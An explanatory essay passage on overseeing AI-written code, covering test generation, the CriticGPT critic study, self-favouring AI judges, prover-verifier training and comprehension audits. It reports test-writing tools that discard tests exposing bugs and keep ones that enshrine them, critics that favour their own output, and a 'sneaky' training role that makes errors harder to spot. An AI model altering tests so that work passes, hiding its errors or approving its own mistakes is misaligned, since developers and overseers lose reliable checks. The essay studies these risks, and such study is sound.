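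Developers increasingly let the model that wrote a program write its tests too. These tests can still catch the model's mistakes. For example, a model may write a program that wrongly relies on `sort` to compare numbers, but still write a test that expects 5, 9, 80. The program returns 5, 80, 9, so the test fails and reveals the mistake. However, the model, or the software around it, may then change the test instead of the program.

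Mathews and Nagappan found this problem in some test-writing tools (*Design Choices Made by LLM-Based Test Generators Prevent Them from Finding Bugs*, 2024). They gave the tools programs that contained real human mistakes. Because the tools were built to produce passing tests, they could discard a test that exposed a bug and keep one that treated the bug as correct behaviour. In the sorting example, such a tool would discard the test that expects 5, 9, 80 and might keep one that expects 5, 80, 9. The developer would then see only passing tests and have more reason to trust the wrong line.

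A model can also misunderstand the task. If the developer wants the highest score first and the model sorts from lowest to highest, it will probably write tests for that order too, and they will all pass. Tests from a second model may repeat the misunderstanding if the request was ambiguous. The developer can guard against both problems by writing a few expected results before seeing the code, as long as the agent can't edit them.

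### AI critics

An AI critic is a model that reads an answer and lists possible mistakes. The reader can then check specific claims instead of searching the whole answer for errors.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes how OpenAI trained an early critic model, CriticGPT, from a version of GPT-4. Contractors added subtle bugs to Python code written by ChatGPT and described each one. They then ranked several critiques of the code, and OpenAI used the rankings for RLHF. Because the contractors knew where a bug was, they could tell a critique that found it from one that merely sounded thorough. This partly avoids the usual weakness of RLHF, that raters can't penalise errors they don't notice.

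McAleese and colleagues compared CriticGPT with contractors who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more of the added bugs than the contractors did. On code with errors that ChatGPT had made itself, contractors preferred the AI critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The researchers think the human reviewers did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, and also because some didn't know the libraries involved.

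One task in Perry and colleagues' security experiment called for a program that opens only files inside a certain folder. ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path started with the folder's name. CriticGPT flagged this as unsafe because a folder with a similar name would pass, such as `/safedir-private` when the allowed folder is `/safedir`. Most people in the original experiment had not solved this task securely, so a critic that reliably caught the fault could have helped them.

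CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs much more often than people did. Longer critiques included more real bugs and more imaginary ones. In an invented example, 10 of 100 functions contain a bug, and a critic flags 8 of them but also 18 of the 90 correct functions. The developer has to investigate 26 warnings to find 8 bugs, and may break working code while trying to fix it.

Contractors who started from comments by the AI critic CriticGPT, which they could delete, edit or add to, wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone. They caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did by itself but reported fewer imaginary ones. People seem to have contributed mostly by rejecting bad warnings, which requires knowing enough to recognise them.

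CriticGPT also found faults in ChatGPT training data, most of it not code, that a human rater had called flawless. When people reviewed the problems CriticGPT reported, they agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second rater judged 6% of supposedly flawless answers that harshly. The figures are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers CriticGPT had flagged, and some reviewers may have believed a convincing but false criticism.

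The study used short pieces of code in a single file, so it provides little evidence about critics that review an agent's changes across a whole project. McAleese and colleagues also warn that critics could introduce consistent biases into the ratings they are meant to improve.

### Critics that share the author's errors

AI review has become routine where agents write more code than people can read. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher who says staff have little choice but to have a second copy of the company's Astra model read the first one's output. If both copies have learned the same false information, the second will approve mistakes based on it.

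How much a critic helps depends on how many errors it catches that the developer misses. Suppose an AI system makes 10 errors and the developer misses 4. If the critic has a 60% chance of catching each error, whether or not the developer missed it, it will catch 2.4 of those 4 on average, leaving 1.6. But if 3 of the 4 come from beliefs the critic shares with the AI system, it will miss those 3 and have a 60% chance of catching the other, leaving 3.4 on average. That critic could still score well on a benchmark by catching errors that developers notice anyway.

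Hossain and colleagues found that AI judges share errors. An AI critic may also favour its own work for other reasons, such as a familiar style, even when it could recognise the faults. In Epoch AI's tests in November 2026, Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that the more capable ones were no less biased towards their own output, and sometimes more biased.

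A critic from a different company should reduce this favouritism, but it removes only some of the shared errors, since models from different companies also make similar mistakes. New information is likely to help more. McAleese and colleagues note that self-correction has worked more clearly when the model received outside information than when it only reread its answer. A critic that runs `scores.sort()` on 9 and 80 can find the mistake even if it would have made the same mistake itself. But the critic still has to interpret the result correctly, and GPT-6 Astra failed to do so in the experiment that Hong and colleagues describe.

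### Training models to write checkable answers

AI companies can also train a model to write answers whose mistakes are easier to see. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), using school maths problems with known answers. A strong model wrote solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, learned to predict whether they were correct. The strong model was rewarded most for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly when it was in a "helpful" role, and for incorrect solutions that the verifier scored highly when it was in a "sneaky" role. The verifier then trained on both kinds of solution, which made it better at detecting incorrect ones.

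The researchers also asked people to judge solutions under a time limit. As training went on, people became more accurate at judging the helpful solutions, although only the small model had taken part in the training. They became less accurate at judging the sneaky ones. The same procedure can produce a model that is good at hiding errors if a company rewards the wrong role.

Checkability had a price. A model trained only to get the right answer became more accurate, while the one trained to be checkable gained roughly half as much. Whether this is worth it depends on how much better readers become at finding the remaining errors. Suppose an accurate model is wrong 10% of the time and readers catch 20% of its errors, so 8 answers in 100 contain an undetected error. If a more checkable model is wrong 15% of the time but readers catch 60% of its errors, only 6 do. If readers caught just 40%,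 9 would, and the more accurate model would be the safer choice. (These percentages are illustrative.)

The method also needs problems with known answers to train the verifier, and many of the questions developers ask have none.

### Auditing what people understand

The measures so far help with one answer at a time, but they do little for a team that no longer understands its own software. In Shen and Tamkin's study, people who asked the AI for explanations did better on the quiz, but a company can't easily tell which of its staff do this. Comprehension audits would test staff members' understanding directly.

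Bodkin and colleagues proposed these audits in October 2026 for companies that develop the most advanced AI models. An independent auditor picks an experiment, a component or a change to how a model is trained, and studies the code and records. The people responsible get short notice of a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, at which they explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They can use AI to find and display material, but not to answer. For every important aspect, at least one of them must give an adequate answer. They don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because researchers don't know.

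If the team fails, it must stop developing that piece of work until someone has learned what was missing, and the company must hold back any release that depends on the work until then. Repeated failures could force the company to withdraw earlier releases. The team can appeal, and managers must not punish individuals for a failure.

Auditors can't examine everything, so they would take a sample. If a share f of the work would fail, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is:

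chance = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 25% of the work fails, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% fails, reaching the same chance takes 90 audits. These figures assume that auditors always recognise a lack of understanding. If they recognised it only half the time, a 25% failure rate would show up in only 12.5% of audits, and they would need 35 audits instead of 17. Auditors who prepare with the same AI systems as the team might also accept a fluent explanation that contains an error they share with the team.

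The proposal has not been tested in practice. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge this, describe their grading standards as immature and call for pilots. They cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully, so expecting an audit might improve understanding even before the audit takes place. But AI companies could choose and pay their auditors, who would then have a reason to be lenient.

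Bodkin and colleagues studied proposed code changes in open-source AI projects to show why audits may be needed. Excluding accounts that submit changes in bulk, reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their early 2024 level by June 2026 for changes with signs of AI use, and to 46% for other changes. The amount of code from regular contributors nearly tripled over the same period, so reviewers may be writing about as many comments as before, but spreading them over much more code.

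### Repairing the public record

A correction in a private chat helps one developer. For it to help others, someone has to post it where they will find it, and they need to know how much to trust it.

One proposal is to label each answer with the model that wrote it, the date it was written, and what the poster checked. If two pages recommend `scores.sort()` and both name the same model, a reader knows not to count them as independent confirmation. Moderators could also find other answers by a model with a known fault. But labels depend on honest posters, because software can't reliably detect AI text. Labels may not make readers more careful either, since those on code changes had no clear effect in Singh and colleagues' experiment.

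Another proposal is to publish AI conversations once they have led to a working solution. The most useful page would include the wrong answer, the right answer, and the test that told them apart, such as sorting 9 and 80. Uploading chats in bulk would recreate the problem Stack Overflow had in December 2022, because someone would have to check them all. Chats can also contain passwords or a company's private code. A short account by the developer who found the mistake would avoid most of these problems, but writing it takes effort that mainly benefits other people.

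Researchers have done more to test ways of repairing old answers. Earlier research found that about a third of the useful criticism in Stack Overflow comments never leads to a change in the answer. In one case, an answer stayed the same for years after a comment warned that a command was deprecated. *Human-Aligned Enhancement of Programming Answers with LLMs Guided by User Feedback* (Bappon, Roy and colleagues, 2026) presents AutoCombat, a browser tool that uses a language model to rewrite an answer based on the comments below it.

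The researchers tested the tool on 790 answers that people had already revised in response to comments, and report that its edits came close to the human ones. In a survey of 58 practitioners, 84.5% said they would use the tool or recommend it. Neither result shows that the repaired answers were correct. The researchers also left out comments that nobody had acted on, because there was no human edit to compare with. The tool is meant for those comments, and people may have ignored some of them because the comments were wrong.

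Bappon and colleagues' tool uses a model that is instructed not to judge whether a comment is right, and to apply a suggested change even if it appears incorrect. This rule stops the model from adding its own mistakes, but it also lets a mistaken comment spoil a good answer. If someone had commented under `scores.sort((a, b) => a - b)` that the part in brackets was unnecessary, the model would have to delete it. Bappon and colleagues could reduce this risk by having the tool run the code before and after each change, or by showing the edit to a knowledgeable person first. The tool also needs people to keep writing comments, and fewer will do so if they take their questions to a private chat.
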